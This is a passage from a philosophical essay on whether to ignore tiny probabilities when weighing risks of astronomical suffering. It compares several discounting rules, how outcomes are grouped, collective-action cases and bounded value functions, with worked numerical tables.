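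According to Kosonen, the philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith argues that we are permitted but not required to ignore small probabilities, and that the threshold may vary between situations. On this view, one agent can turn down option 3 and another can choose it without either making a mistake.

None of these grounds determines a single threshold. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which considers cut-offs of one in a million, a billion and a trillion, says, "Any choice feels somewhat arbitrary." The exact threshold hardly matters for options 2 and 3, because any threshold between their probabilities separates them. It matters much more for real s-risks, whose probabilities might lie anywhere in that range.

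### Naive and lexical discounting

Even with an agreed threshold, we need a rule for applying it. The simplest is what Kosonen calls naive discounting. The agent lists an option's possible outcomes and drops those with a probability below the threshold *t*. The remaining probabilities no longer add up to 1, so the agent divides each by their total and then calculates expected utility as usual:

*V* = Σ *p*(*o*)*u*(*o*) / Σ *p*(*o*)

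Here *p*(*o*) is the probability of outcome *o* and *u*(*o*) is its utility, and both sums include only the outcomes for which *p*(*o*) is at least *t*. (Smith describes the same procedure as de minimis expected utility theory. It has a well-known difficulty with how finely one divides outcomes, since a sufficiently detailed description makes every outcome improbable.)

Naive discounting violates statewise dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it turns out at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some state. In Kosonen's first case, prospect A pays $1,000,000 in a state with a probability below the threshold and nothing otherwise, while prospect B never pays anything. A naive discounter ignores the million dollars and so is indifferent between A and B. Similarly, a naive discounter would see no reason to remove the catastrophe in option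 3, even if doing so had no downside.

Lexical discounting is meant to fix this by using the ignored outcomes to break ties. If two options have the same value after discounting, the agent compares their full expected utilities, so A beats B. But Kosonen shows that lexical discounting violates dominance in a slightly more complicated case. She sets the threshold at 0.03, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic simple.

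| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B is better than A in state 2 and the same everywhere else. In A, the chance of $100 is 0.01. The agent drops it, which leaves a 0.50 chance of $10 out of a total probability of 0.99, so A is worth about $5.05. In B, the chance of $100 is 0.02, which is still below the threshold. Dropping it leaves a 0.49 chance of $10 out of 0.98, so B is worth $5. The agent therefore prefers A, and a tie-breaking rule would not apply because the two values differ.

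The case is more disturbing if the amounts are units of suffering. B then causes 100 units in state 2, where A causes 10, and is otherwise identical. By the same arithmetic, the agent counts 5.05 units for A and 5 for B, and chooses B. B scores better because its outcome in state 2 is ten times worse, which moves that outcome into a group the agent ignores. A planner who followed this rule could make a policy look better by turning one of its moderate risks into a horrific one, as long as the total chance of horrific outcomes stayed below the threshold.

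Monton suggests adding dominance to the rule as a separate requirement. The agent could reject dominated options before discounting, although Kosonen thinks this looks ad hoc. It also makes the agent's preferences circular. Suppose a third option, C, causes 5.02 units of suffering for certain. Comparing two options at a time, the agent prefers B to C because 5 is less than 5.02, C to A because 5.02 is less than 5.05, and A to B because A dominates B.

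Monton also replies that dominance violations shouldn't count against discounting, because expected utility theory has a similar problem with possible states of probability zero. But another form of discounting avoids the violations in these cases, so discounters don't need this reply.

### Tail discounting

Under tail discounting, a rule that Kosonen takes from Beckstead and Thomas, the agent ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best and removes a total probability of *t* from each end. If an outcome lies across the boundary, the agent removes only part of its probability. The agent then divides the remaining probabilities by 1 − 2*t* and calculates expected utility. If options tie, the agent compares their expected utilities using the original probabilities. Describing outcomes in more detail makes no difference, because it does not change their order.

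In the suffering version of the last case, the agent removes a probability of 0.03 from the worst end of each option. This takes away A's 0.01 chance of 100 units and 0.02 of its chance of 10 units, and B's 0.02 chance of 100 units and 0.01 of its chance of 10 units. Both options are left with a 0.48 chance of 10 units. The agent also removes 0.03 from the best end, where there is no suffering, and divides by 0.94, so each option scores about 5.11. The full expected amounts are 6 units for A and 6.9 for B, and the agent correctly chooses A.

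Tail discounting also ranks the three original options as desired. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000 and nothing else is at stake. The catastrophe in option 3 is the worst outcome, so it is discarded first. The rest of the discarded probability comes from the catastrophe in option 2, which loses almost a tenth of its probability. Option 2 then prevents about 900 units of expected suffering rather than 1,000, option 1 prevents 100, and option 3 matters only as a tie-breaker.

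The main known drawback of tail discounting is that someone who follows it can end up paying for something they could have kept for free. Another drawback is that its verdict on option 3 depends on what else the agent expects, because the rule ignores the worst outcomes overall, and an unlikely scenario isn't necessarily among them. Kosonen notes that a tail discounter would pay Pascal's mugger if they already thought they had a reasonable chance of an equally great reward for some unrelated reason.

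The same applies to suffering. Suppose the agent also faces an unavoidable 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe with 10<sup>24</sup> units of suffering. Only a tenth of that chance falls within the cut, so the agent no longer ignores suffering of that size. Removing a further 10<sup>−20</sup> chance of such a catastrophe then counts in full, as 10,000 units, and option 3 beats option 2. Tail discounting can therefore require an agent to act on tiny changes in probability if the outcome is likely enough.

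### Why extinction survives the cut

Kosonen argues that discounting small probabilities does not undermine concern about the long-term future in general. Many estimates of existential risk, such as Toby Ord's 1 in 6 for the next hundred years, are well above any reasonable threshold. Under tail discounting, human extinction would matter even if it were extremely unlikely, because it is not an extreme outcome. The future might be much better than extinction, but it might also be worse, since human and animal suffering may already outweigh the good in the world and may continue to do so. If both possibilities are likely enough, extinction falls in the middle of the ranking of outcomes, and tail discounting ignores only outcomes at the ends.

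Kosonen also considers whether tail discounting might remove the best futures, in which humanity settles space or creates vast numbers of digital minds. Most of the people counted in many arguments for preventing extinction live in such futures. She replies that an ordinary future on Earth has enough people to support these arguments. On the figures she uses, $10,000 can either save 2.5 lives through malaria prevention or lower the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI by 1 in 10 billion. The second does more good if the catastrophe would prevent more than 25 billion future lives. With a population of 11 billion and lifespans of 80 years, Earth would reach that number in about 182 years.

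Neither argument works for s-risks. The worst futures are at the bad end of the ranking by definition, so a tail discounter removes them first. Removing them uses up the cut before it reaches extinction, which helps to keep extinction in the middle. But if all the futures worse than extinction had a combined probability below the threshold, the agent would remove them all and then begin to remove extinction too. An ordinary future on Earth is also no substitute, because an s-risk must involve far more suffering than Earth has ever contained. If the only ways to reach that scale are space settlement and digital minds, and the terrible versions of both fall within the cut, no s-risks are left.

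### How much of a suffering risk the cut removes

Suppose that s-risks have a total probability of 1 in 1,000 and are worse than every other possible outcome. With Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, a tail discounter ignores the worst tenth of that risk. If all s-risks were equally bad, this would remove a tenth of their expected suffering. If their severity instead follows a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.16, it removes 0.1<sup>1 − 1/1.16</sup> of their expected suffering, or about 73%. For a lognormal distribution with σ = 2, the share is about 76%.

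This calculation uses assumed inputs, and Kosonen's chapter on the far future does not draw this consequence for suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that s-risks as a whole are too probable to neglect, but tail discounting can exclude most of a risk's expected suffering even when the risk's probability is well above the threshold.

The same formula gives the share removed for other thresholds and probabilities, again with an index of 1.16:

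| Threshold | Risk of 1 in 10 | Risk of 1 in 1,000 | Risk of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | 39% | 73% | 100% |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | 1% | 2% | 5% |

Applying Buffon's threshold removes more than a third of the expected suffering from the calculation for even a 1 in 10 risk. A programme to eliminate a 1 in 1,000 risk would keep only 27% of its value. If it had looked three times as good as a programme to prevent extinction before the threshold was applied, it would look slightly worse afterwards.

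Work aimed at the worst cases does even more poorly. A programme that prevented every outcome in the worst tenth of the 1 in 1,000 risk would prevent 73% of the risk's expected suffering, but it would get credit for only about 7%, because the next tenth would then be at the end of the ranking and the agent would remove that instead. A programme that prevented the second-worst tenth but not the worst would get the same credit while doing only a tenth as much good. The tie-breaker favours the first programme, but the second would win if it had any extra benefit that counted, however slight. A third programme that made the worst outcomes less severe, but still worse than all the others, would get no credit except in a tie.

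A gentler rule limits the worst outcomes instead of removing them. In what Kosonen calls stochastic discounting, the agent treats outcomes beyond the threshold as if they were only as bad as the outcome at the threshold. For a 1 in 1,000 risk with Buffon's threshold, this reduces the loss from 73% to about 63%. Kosonen points out that one version of the rule needs an objective zero point, which is easy to supply if only suffering counts, since the zero point is then no suffering.

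One could also ignore only the best outcomes and still count the worst. This would protect work on s-risks, but if there is no limit on how bad suffering can be, it would fully restore negative fanaticism. The symmetrical rule already has an uneven effect for someone who cares only about suffering. The best outcomes contain little or no suffering, so nearly all the suffering that the rule ignores is in the worst ones.

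The result is less severe for people who also value happiness and define s-risks broadly. They may think a vast future is excellent overall if only one being in ten billion is miserable. That future would be near the good end of their ranking, so the cut at the bad end would not affect it, although the cut at the good end might. The cut at the bad end mainly affects futures that are worse than nearly all others, which are the futures that most concern people who prioritise worst cases.

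Someone who wants to keep that priority and still refuse option 3 can choose a threshold close to Monton's, which removes only about 2% of the expected suffering in a 1 in 1,000 risk. They would then have to accept that sufficiently great suffering at a probability of 10<sup>−15</sup> can outweigh any given certain harm. They would also need a reason to prefer Monton's threshold, based on fifty coin flips, to Buffon's, based on the death of a man of 56, because Buffon's removes most of the case for working on the same risk.

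## What counts as one outcome or one act

Suppose there are 1,000 independent scenarios, each with a one in a million probability of causing a million units of suffering. An agent who ignores probabilities below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, and who considers each scenario separately, will ignore all of them. But the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.999999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the threshold. The expected suffering is about 1,000 units, the same as in option 2. Whether the agent ignores the risk therefore depends on whether they count it as one outcome or a thousand.

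Any outcome becomes improbable if we describe it in enough detail. Kosonen calls this the outcome individuation problem. One of her examples is human extinction from an asteroid impact between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055. A century has about 877,000 hours, so if we spread Ord's 1 in 6 risk of existential catastrophe evenly over them, each hour gets about 1 in 5 million. Kosonen thinks that no acceptable rule could tell us to ignore a risk of 1 in 6. We can reject bad rules on that basis, but it doesn't tell us how to group outcomes. A sceptic about s-risks could divide permanent tyranny into a thousand kinds, and someone who worries about s-risks could recombine them, without either of them changing their mind about how likely anything is.

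### Grouping by value

According to Kosonen, the least arbitrary way to group outcomes is by how good or bad they are. Two outcomes count as the same if the agent has no preference between them. The 1,000 scenarios all contain a million units of suffering, so they form a single outcome with a probability of about 1 in 1,000, and the agent takes that outcome into account.

But this works only because the amounts are exactly equal. If one scenario contained one extra unit, another two, and so on, the agent would prefer some scenarios to others and would have to ignore them all, even though the risk had become slightly worse. Real catastrophes would almost never be exactly equally bad. Kosonen points out that extinction on one day differs slightly in value from extinction on the next, so this method could make an agent ignore extinction however likely it was.

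An agent could respond by lowering the threshold whenever every outcome falls below it. This doesn't help here, because the outcome with no catastrophe has a probability of 0.999, well above the threshold. It also doesn't help when every outcome has a probability of zero, as when an ideally sharp dart lands on a board where each point has a different value.

### Merging neighbouring outcomes

*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay that defends discounting, suggests combining similar outcomes before applying the threshold. The agent starts with one outcome and adds similar ones until their total probability meets the threshold. The agent then treats the group as a single outcome with the group's average value.

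The essay also shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and an agent can either prevent one unit of suffering for certain or choose one of two gambles:

| | Chance of 1 in 1.5 million | Another chance of 1 in 1.5 million | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | Prevents 10 million units | Prevents 1 unit | Prevents nothing |
| Gamble B | Prevents 10 million units | Prevents 9 million units | Prevents nothing |

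In each gamble, the two good outcomes have a combined probability of about 1.3 in a million, so the agent merges and counts them. Gamble A then has an expected value of about 6.7 units and beats the certain option. But nearly all of that value comes from a 1 in 1.5 million chance of preventing 10 million units. The agent was supposed to ignore that chance, and counts it only after averaging it with an almost worthless outcome.

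The essay therefore adds a tolerance, so that the agent might merge only outcomes whose values are within a factor of ten of each other. Gamble A is then worth nothing and gamble B is worth about 12.7 units, which seems right to someone who cares about a large benefit only when it is likely enough.

Someone has to choose the tolerance as well as the threshold, and the choice can matter as much. Suppose the 1,000 scenarios are spread evenly over six orders of magnitude of severity. Each tenfold range contains about 167 of them, with a combined probability of 1 in 6,000, so an agent using Buffon's threshold counts them all. If they are spread over twelve orders of magnitude, each range contains about 83, with a combined probability of 1 in 12,000, and the agent ignores them all. The agent would also ignore them all in the first case if the tolerance were a factor of three instead of ten. The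 chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 in all three cases. The essay concedes that its method fails in a similar case, with two million equally likely outcomes that are each a hundred times better than the last.

### Trimming the ends

Pruss's *How to discount small probabilities* (2022) gives another example in which simple discounting fails. Someone picks a random whole number between −1 and some very large number, and the player wins that many dollars. If the largest number is a million, the game is worth about half a million dollars, but each possible outcome has a probability of only about one in a million, so a player using Buffon's threshold would ignore all of them.

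Pruss proposes ranking the outcomes and trimming both ends. Like stochastic discounting, this limits the extreme outcomes instead of removing them. The game keeps nearly all its value. If the 1,000 scenarios differ in severity, an agent who trims a probability of 1 in 10,000 from the worst end loses only the worst hundred and still counts the other 900. The result doesn't depend on how finely the agent describes the scenarios.

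Trimming works better than grouping by value or merging neighbours, but it requires the agent to rank whole futures. An organisation that considered only its own scenario, with a probability of one in a million, would trim it away entirely. The agent must also decide what to rank. In a variant Kosonen describes, the agent ranks the differences an option makes compared with doing nothing, from the largest loss to the largest gain, and then ignores both ends. The agent may then ignore the benefit of a project that slightly lowers the risk of a likely catastrophe, since preventing the catastrophe would be an enormous and very improbable gain. Under the ordinary version, the agent might count that benefit in full.

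### The probability of making a difference

Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a project lowers that probability by one part in 10,000. The project then has a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would involve 10<sup>10</sup> units of suffering, the project prevents 1,000 units in expectation, as many as option 2. The probability of the catastrophe is above Buffon's threshold, but the chance that the project prevents it is a thousand times below the threshold.

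State discounting ignores improbable states instead of improbable outcomes. A state is a way the world might be that, together with the agent's choice, settles what happens. In the simplest version of this example there are three:

| | Catastrophe either way | Project prevents it | No catastrophe either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.0009999 | 0.0000001 | 0.999 |
| Fund the project | Catastrophe, minus the cost | No catastrophe, minus the cost | No catastrophe, minus the cost |
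| Do nothing | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |

Once the agent ignores the middle state, the project has a cost and no benefit. Kosonen calls this kind of reasoning the No Difference Argument. In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, she describes it as the strongest of the three arguments she considers that discounting small probabilities undermines concern for the far future. By her figures, donating $10,000 to AI safety lowers the risk of extinction over the next century by 1 in 10 billion. Donating it to pandemic prevention lowers the risk by 1 in 50 trillion, and to asteroid detection by 1 in 33,000 trillion. Buffon and Condorcet would ignore all three reductions, while Monton's threshold excludes only the one from asteroid detection.

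State discounting also depends on how we divide up states. If we distinguish states by the value of their outcomes, each of the 1,000 scenarios would be a separate state with a probability of one in a million. State discounting could then give no weight to a project that eliminated all of them, even though the project would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a difference.

State discounting can also produce circular preferences. In one of Kosonen's cases, the threshold is 2% and an AI catastrophe has a probability of 5%. A pure safety programme lowers this to 3%. A mixed programme lowers it to 4% and also saves one life. A malaria charity saves two lives and leaves the risk unchanged.

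| Comparison | Difference in risk | Does it count? | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure programme and charity | 2 percentage points | Yes | Pure programme |
| Charity and mixed programme | 1 percentage point | No | Charity |
| Mixed and pure programmes | 1 percentage point | No | Mixed programme |

The agent could avoid the circle by comparing all three options at once. This divides the 2% state in which the pure programme prevents a catastrophe into two states of 1%, because the mixed programme works in only one of them. The agent ignores both and chooses the charity. So adding an option that the agent doesn't choose can reverse the choice between the other two. Comparing each option only with doing nothing avoids both problems, but Kosonen shows that the agent may then prefer an option that is certain to turn out no better and might turn out worse. Tarsney cites a more general argument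 by the philosopher Cibinel that ignoring small probabilities cannot prevent fanaticism without creating circular preferences.

Tarsney also questions the focus on making a difference. He thinks we should ultimately care about how well things turn out. He adds that if history is very sensitive to small changes, every choice might have a substantial chance of preventing a catastrophe and an almost equal chance of causing one.

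That possibility creates a further problem for state discounting. Suppose funding the project changes so many small events that whether the catastrophe happens with the project is independent of whether it would have happened without the project. The project then prevents a catastrophe with probability of about 0.0009990 and causes one with probability of about 0.0009989. Both are well above Buffon's threshold, so the agent counts both and credits the project with the difference, which is still one in ten million. The project lowers the risk by the same amount in a chaotic world as in an orderly one, so it is hard to see why it should be worth funding only in the chaotic one.

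### When everyone ignores the asteroid

Kosonen's main objection to the No Difference Argument is that a group of people who follow it can bring about a disaster that they could easily have prevented. Suppose an asteroid will almost certainly hit Earth unless someone stops it. There are 100,000 defence systems, each with a different operator and an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of stopping the asteroid, and using one requires a small sacrifice. If everyone tries, the chance of success is about 99.3%. But no single operator has more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of making a difference, so if they all ignore chances below Buffon's threshold, they all do nothing and the asteroid almost certainly hits.

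She has a second version for people who ignore improbable outcomes instead of improbable states. In it, many asteroids are approaching, each very unlikely to hit, and each system can target only one. The 1,000 suffering scenarios would work the same way if a separate team could prevent each one. Every team would ignore its own scenario, leaving a 1 in 1,000 risk that the teams could have removed together.

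Kosonen argues that to avoid such results, people who discount small probabilities must ask whether everyone involved has a non-negligible chance of making a difference together. If the projects' effects add up, 1,000 projects like the one above would reach Buffon's threshold, and 70 would reach Condorcet's. Kosonen concludes that discounting gives us no good reason to stop trying to prevent existential catastrophes, because if we should count the group's chance, it is too large to discount, and if we shouldn't, the asteroid case makes discounting implausible.

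Whether the group's chance is large enough still depends on the threshold. Kosonen cites a conservative estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the probability of a catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000. That is above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's. To exceed Buffon's, one would need the less conservative figures she mentions. For instance, if the risk is 5% and the money removes a hundredth of it, the reduction is 1 in 2,000.

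Adding people raises the group's chance of success only if their individual chances are at least partly independent. Kosonen imagines a googolplex of people who each face Pascal's mugger. Either the mugger has magic powers or he doesn't, so the chance that anyone receives the reward stays tiny even if they all pay. Likewise, if a thousand projects could help only if the same very unlikely theory of consciousness were correct, the chance that any of them helps would stay tiny. Counting the group's chance therefore strengthens the case for work on many separate risks more than the case for work on one speculative risk, however many people join in.

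### Repeated choices and policies

A similar problem arises for one person over time, because small daily risks add up. Someone who applied Buffon's threshold would accept, every day, a 1 in 20,000 risk of a year of agony for a small pleasure, although the chance of at least one such year reaches 63% after about 55 years.

According to Kosonen, Yoaav Isaacs raised a dynamic objection to discounting in 2016, and Nicholas J. J. Smith and Monton replied that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. If the combined risk of those choices is above the threshold, the agent should not ignore the risk in any of them. This reply assumes that a rational agent can commit now to what they will do later. Someone who expects to break that commitment can't count on making the later choices as planned.

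*Some thoughts on fanaticism* applies the same idea to seatbelts. The risk of dying in a car is about 1 in 500 million per mile. A driver who considered each mile separately might never wear a seatbelt, although the lifetime risk is about 1 in 100. The essay recommends choosing a policy for all the miles together. Pruss likewise suggests trimming the possible results of whole policies, so that small chances count if they come up often enough.

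This is sensible advice for drivers, but the boundaries of a policy are as hard to define as the boundaries of an outcome. In the comments on the essay, one reader asks about a person who will drive only one mile in their life. The essay's author accepts that wearing a seatbelt might then be fanatical, which seems strange when it takes so little effort. The reader also asks whether driving and cycling belong together. If they are separate, we could seemingly also separate main roads from side roads, and keep dividing until every risk is small enough to ignore. But if we group them, we could go on to include every choice that might kill us, and the threshold would hardly ever apply.

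In another of the reader's examples, all eight billion people on Earth each accept a one-in-a-million risk of a terrible experience to avoid a trivial inconvenience, and about 8,000 of them have the experience. The author is willing to call those 8,000 rational but unlucky. But if each person were imposing the risk on someone else, the author would be much more inclined to add the risks together. Work on s-risks is closer to this second case, because the people who make sacrifices to prevent a future catastrophe are mostly not those who would suffer in it.

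### Whether the choice of group can be principled

Another commenter on the essay would treat a lifetime differently from a group because people have much more influence over their own future choices than over what humanity does about existential risk. Someone who finds an excuse for not wearing a seatbelt today, for example, can use the same excuse tomorrow. On this view, Smith and Monton are right about sequences of choices, but their reply does not apply to thousands of strangers who each make a small donation.

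A comment on *Summary*, an online summary of Kosonen's argument, argues further that utilitarians judge an act by the welfare it might lead to, so they compare the options they actually have. An individual donor can't choose what everyone else donates, and the commenter sees no good reason for a utilitarian to care about the probability of a result that only the whole group could bring about. This is a serious objection to counting the group's chance, but it doesn't support ignoring small probabilities. A utilitarian who maximises expected value already has a reason to use their asteroid defence system, as long as the cost is low enough.

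Kosonen discusses several ways to justify counting the group's chance. One is that groups may have reasons to act, and their members reasons to do their part. Julia Nefsky argues that someone can help cause a result without making a difference to it, as long as it is still uncertain whether enough others will help. Kosonen doubts that Nefsky would apply this to the asteroid case. Rule consequentialists would ask which rule has the best results if people accept it, and a rule of trying to stop asteroids seems better than a rule of leaving them to others.

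Evidential decision theory gives the clearest account of who belongs to the group. It recommends the act that the agent would most like to learn they had chosen, given what that choice indicates about everything else. If the operators all reason alike, one operator's decision to try is strong evidence that the others will try too, and that the asteroid will probably miss. The group consists of everyone whose choices are correlated with the agent's, with each person counted in proportion to the strength of the correlation. But the correlations between real donors may be weak, in which case each donor still has only a negligible chance of making a difference.

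All of these answers face a trade-off that Kosonen describes. The fewer people an agent takes into account, the more often groups of discounters will bring about avoidable disasters. The more people the agent counts, the more the right choice depends on unrelated strangers, which violates separability. It may also be impossible to know how many such people there are. An agent who thinks there is a tiny chance that countless others face similar choices must decide whether to ignore that chance. If they ignore it, the group is small, so ignoring the chance looks correct, but if they count it, the group is enormous, so counting it looks correct.

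On its own, option 3's probability of 10<sup>−20</sup> is far below every proposed threshold. But if 10<sup>17</sup> agents across the universe could each remove an independent risk of that size, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be about 1 in 1,000 if none of them acted. An agent who counted them all would have to choose option 3, while an agent who counted only people on Earth would turn it down.

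## Limits on how bad suffering can be

Rules for ignoring small probabilities change how an agent treats the odds but not how bad suffering is. Someone can also refuse option 3 by accepting the odds and holding that additional suffering counts for less once there is enough of it. This requires a value function that is bounded below, meaning that no amount of suffering can be worse than some finite limit.

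If the limit is *B*, a horror with probability *p* can add at most *p* times *B* to an option's expected badness, however much suffering it contains. If a guaranteed loss is worse than *p* times *B*, no horror at that probability can outweigh it, so negative fanaticism is false. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill, uses the same argument to show that a tiny chance of paradise need not outweigh a guaranteed good.

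A limit works somewhat like a probability threshold, except that the threshold depends on the size of the certain loss. If *B* is a million units, a certain loss of 100 units outweighs any horror with a probability below about 1 in 10,000, but a certain loss of one unit outweighs only horrors below about 1 in a million. The agent will therefore still wear a seatbelt for a single mile, because the inconvenience is so small. The agent also doesn't have to settle what counts as one outcome, since dividing an outcome into equally bad parts leaves the expected total unchanged.

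The lower limit could apply to a separate utility function used to rank prospects, rather than to value itself. Beckstead and Thomas point out that someone could rank prospects this way and still think every unit of suffering equally bad. That person would be extremely risk-seeking when outcomes are terrible. The calculations below are the same on either reading.

### The three options under a limit

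A simple function for the badness of *x* units of suffering is

*D*(*x*) = *Bx* / (*B* + *x*)

Small amounts count almost in full, an amount equal to *B* counts for half of *B*, and larger amounts count for closer and closer to *B* without reaching it. The expected badness that each option prevents is *D* times the probability of the harm.

| Limit *B* | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Ranking |
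|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99 | 9.9 | 10<sup>−16</sup> | 1, 2, 3 |
| 111,000 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 10<sup>−15</sup> | 1 and 2 tie |
| 1 million | 100 | 500 | 10<sup>−14</sup> | 2, 1, 3 |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 100 | 1,000 | 10<sup>−5</sup> | 2, 1, 3 |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 100 | 1,000 | 99 | 2, 1, 3 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 3, 2, 1 |

Option 2 beats option 1 only if the limit, *B*, is above 111,000 units. For option 3 to beat option 1, *B* must be about 10<sup>22</sup>, and to beat option 2, about 10<sup>23</sup>. As a rough rule, an unlikely catastrophe outweighs a guaranteed loss only if *B* is greater than the loss divided by the catastrophe's probability.

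Any limit between 111,000 and 10<sup>22</sup> units gives the ranking that many people want, so an agent with some reason to place the limit in that range doesn't need to know its exact value. But choosing a limit because it gives the right ranking does not explain why the ranking is right. Someone who sets the limit at 10,000 units will conclude that it is never worth accepting 100 certain units to prevent a catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the function itself gives no reason to think them mistaken.

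A limit also affects choices in which no probability is small. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this with coin tosses that lead to different numbers of happy years. In a version for suffering, heads brings 10<sup>10</sup> units of suffering and tails brings one. The agent can change the gamble so that heads brings 10<sup>80</sup> units and tails brings none. With a limit of 10,000, the change makes heads only 0.01 units worse but tails almost one unit better. The agent should therefore accept an even chance of 10<sup>70</sup> times as much agony to avoid an even chance of one unit. A probability threshold would not have this result, because it discounts only small probabilities.

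### Suffering that no option affects

These calculations assume that the world contains no other suffering. Suppose instead that there are *X* units elsewhere, whatever the agent does. A further *x* units then add *D*(*X* + *x*) − *D*(*X*), which equals

[*B* / (*B* + *X*)]² × (*B* + *X*)*x* / (*B* + *X* + *x*)

The first part is the same for every option, so it affects how much they all matter but not their order. The second part is the original function with *B* + *X* in place of *B*, so the ranking depends only on *B* + *X*. The next table uses a limit of 10,000 units.

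| Background suffering *X* | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 9.9 | 10<sup>−16</sup> | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1 million | 0.0098 | 0.049 | 10<sup>−18</sup> | 2, 1, 3 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>−38</sup> | 10<sup>−37</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>−37</sup> | 3, 2, 1 |

Option 2 overtakes option 1 once *X* passes about 101,000 units, and option 3 overtakes option 1 once *B* + *X* passes about 10<sup>22</sup>. Someone who adopted a very low limit to avoid fanaticism could still reach the fanatical ranking because of suffering in galaxies that nobody can reach. This is an example of the failure of separability in the distant-galaxy argument.

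A different curve would still have this problem. *The Saturation View* suggests functions that stay almost straight until they approach the limit, such as *x* / (1 + *x*<sup>10</sup>)<sup>1/10</sup> for a limit of 1. If we rescale that function to a limit of 10,000, option 2 overtakes option 1 at about a million units of background suffering instead of 101,000, and option 3 does so at about 10<sup>23</sup>.

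Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that if the universe contains vast numbers of other civilisations, an agent who puts a limit on how much value the whole universe can have will behave almost exactly like one who sets no limit. This is because humanity could change the total value only very slightly, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. The argument is about good futures, but it applies equally to suffering.

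The choice between options 1 and 3 depends on how sure the agent is about the rest of the universe. Suppose the limit is 10,000 units and the agent is nearly certain that *X* is 10<sup>24</sup>, but allows a slight chance that it is zero. Option 1 prevents 99 units of badness if *X* is zero, but only 10<sup>−38</sup> units if *X* is 10<sup>24</sup>. Option 3 beats option 1 only if the chance that *X* is zero is below about 5 × 10<sup>−39</sup>. Nobody should be that confident about distant galaxies. With a limit this low, an ordinary agent would choose as if there were little suffering elsewhere, even if they thought that extremely unlikely.

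That is a strange way to avoid fanaticism, because the agent now acts on a different unlikely possibility. Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar case in a utopia whose historians have good records of a happy past but can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that an earlier generation hid terrible events. If the past was as good as it seems, the world is already so close to the upper limit on value that helping everyone alive would hardly improve it. An act that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true may therefore be better than one that helps everyone only if it is false.

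The same thing happens with records of a terrible past. With a limit of 10,000 units and records of a million units of past suffering, a further unit counts about 10,000 times as much if the records are false as if they are true. An agent who is 99.9% sure that the records are accurate should still prefer an act that prevents one unit only if they are false to an act that prevents ten units only if they are true.

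Some background suffering is beyond serious doubt, though, including everything that people and animals have suffered on Earth. An s-risk vastly exceeds that total by definition, so even if the limit is very low, *B* + *X* is at least as large as Earth's past suffering. By the rough rule above, removing a 1 in 1,000 chance of an s-risk is then better than preventing any certain harm smaller than about a thousandth of that past suffering. Most projects could not hope to prevent nearly that much. A low limit is therefore compatible with giving priority to s-risks at ordinary odds, but this conclusion depends partly on how much animals such as dinosaurs suffered in the past.

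One could avoid this dependence by considering only the difference that humanity makes, and limiting how bad that difference can be. *No Easy Eutopia* objects that such views violate stochastic dominance. For example, suppose the world will contain 0, 1 million or 2 million units of suffering, each with probability 1/3. An act would change these amounts to 2 million, 0 and 1 million respectively, and add one unit in every case. The act is clearly bad, because it leaves the possible totals and their probabilities the same except for the extra unit. But if the agent applies the curve to differences, with a limit of 1 million, the added 2 million units count for only about 667,000, while the two reductions of 1 million count for 500,000 each. On this view, the agent should therefore perform the act.

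### Parfit's two hells

This leaves open whether extra suffering could matter less because there is already a great deal of it. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, came to the question through population ethics. He wanted to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that some enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with an excellent quality of life. One way to avoid it is to say that quality of life always matters but that, within any period, the value of additional happiness has an upper limit. On this view, once a population is large enough, adding more people can't make up for worse lives.

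Parfit asked whether the same could be true of suffering and answered with two imaginary hells. In Hell One, ten innocent people suffer agony for fifty years. In Hell Two, ten million innocent people suffer just as badly for fifty years minus a day. Each person in Hell Two is slightly better off, but the total suffering is nearly a million times greater. Parfit thought we could deny that this makes Hell Two worse only by saying that extra suffering eventually stops mattering for practical purposes. He found that claim much more implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion. In his view, adding one more person in extreme agony is always equally bad, however many others are suffering.

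The function *D* correctly ranks Hell Two as worse than Hell One. With a limit of 10,000 person-years of agony, Hell One has a badness of 476 and Hell Two has a badness of almost 10,000. One more victim always makes things worse. But if Hell Two already exists, a second hell of the same size adds only 0.1. Under *D*, torturing another ten million people for fifty years is then about as bad as torturing one person for five weeks in a world without other suffering. This is close enough to Parfit's description that his objection still applies.

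Beckstead and Thomas share this doubt. They are also sceptical, though less so, of an upper limit on the value of extra happy years. Interpreting the limit on how bad suffering can be as an attitude to risk avoids saying that later victims matter less. But the agent would still act as if later victims mattered less whenever a choice involved risk, as nearly every decision about the far future does.

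### Limiting happiness but not suffering

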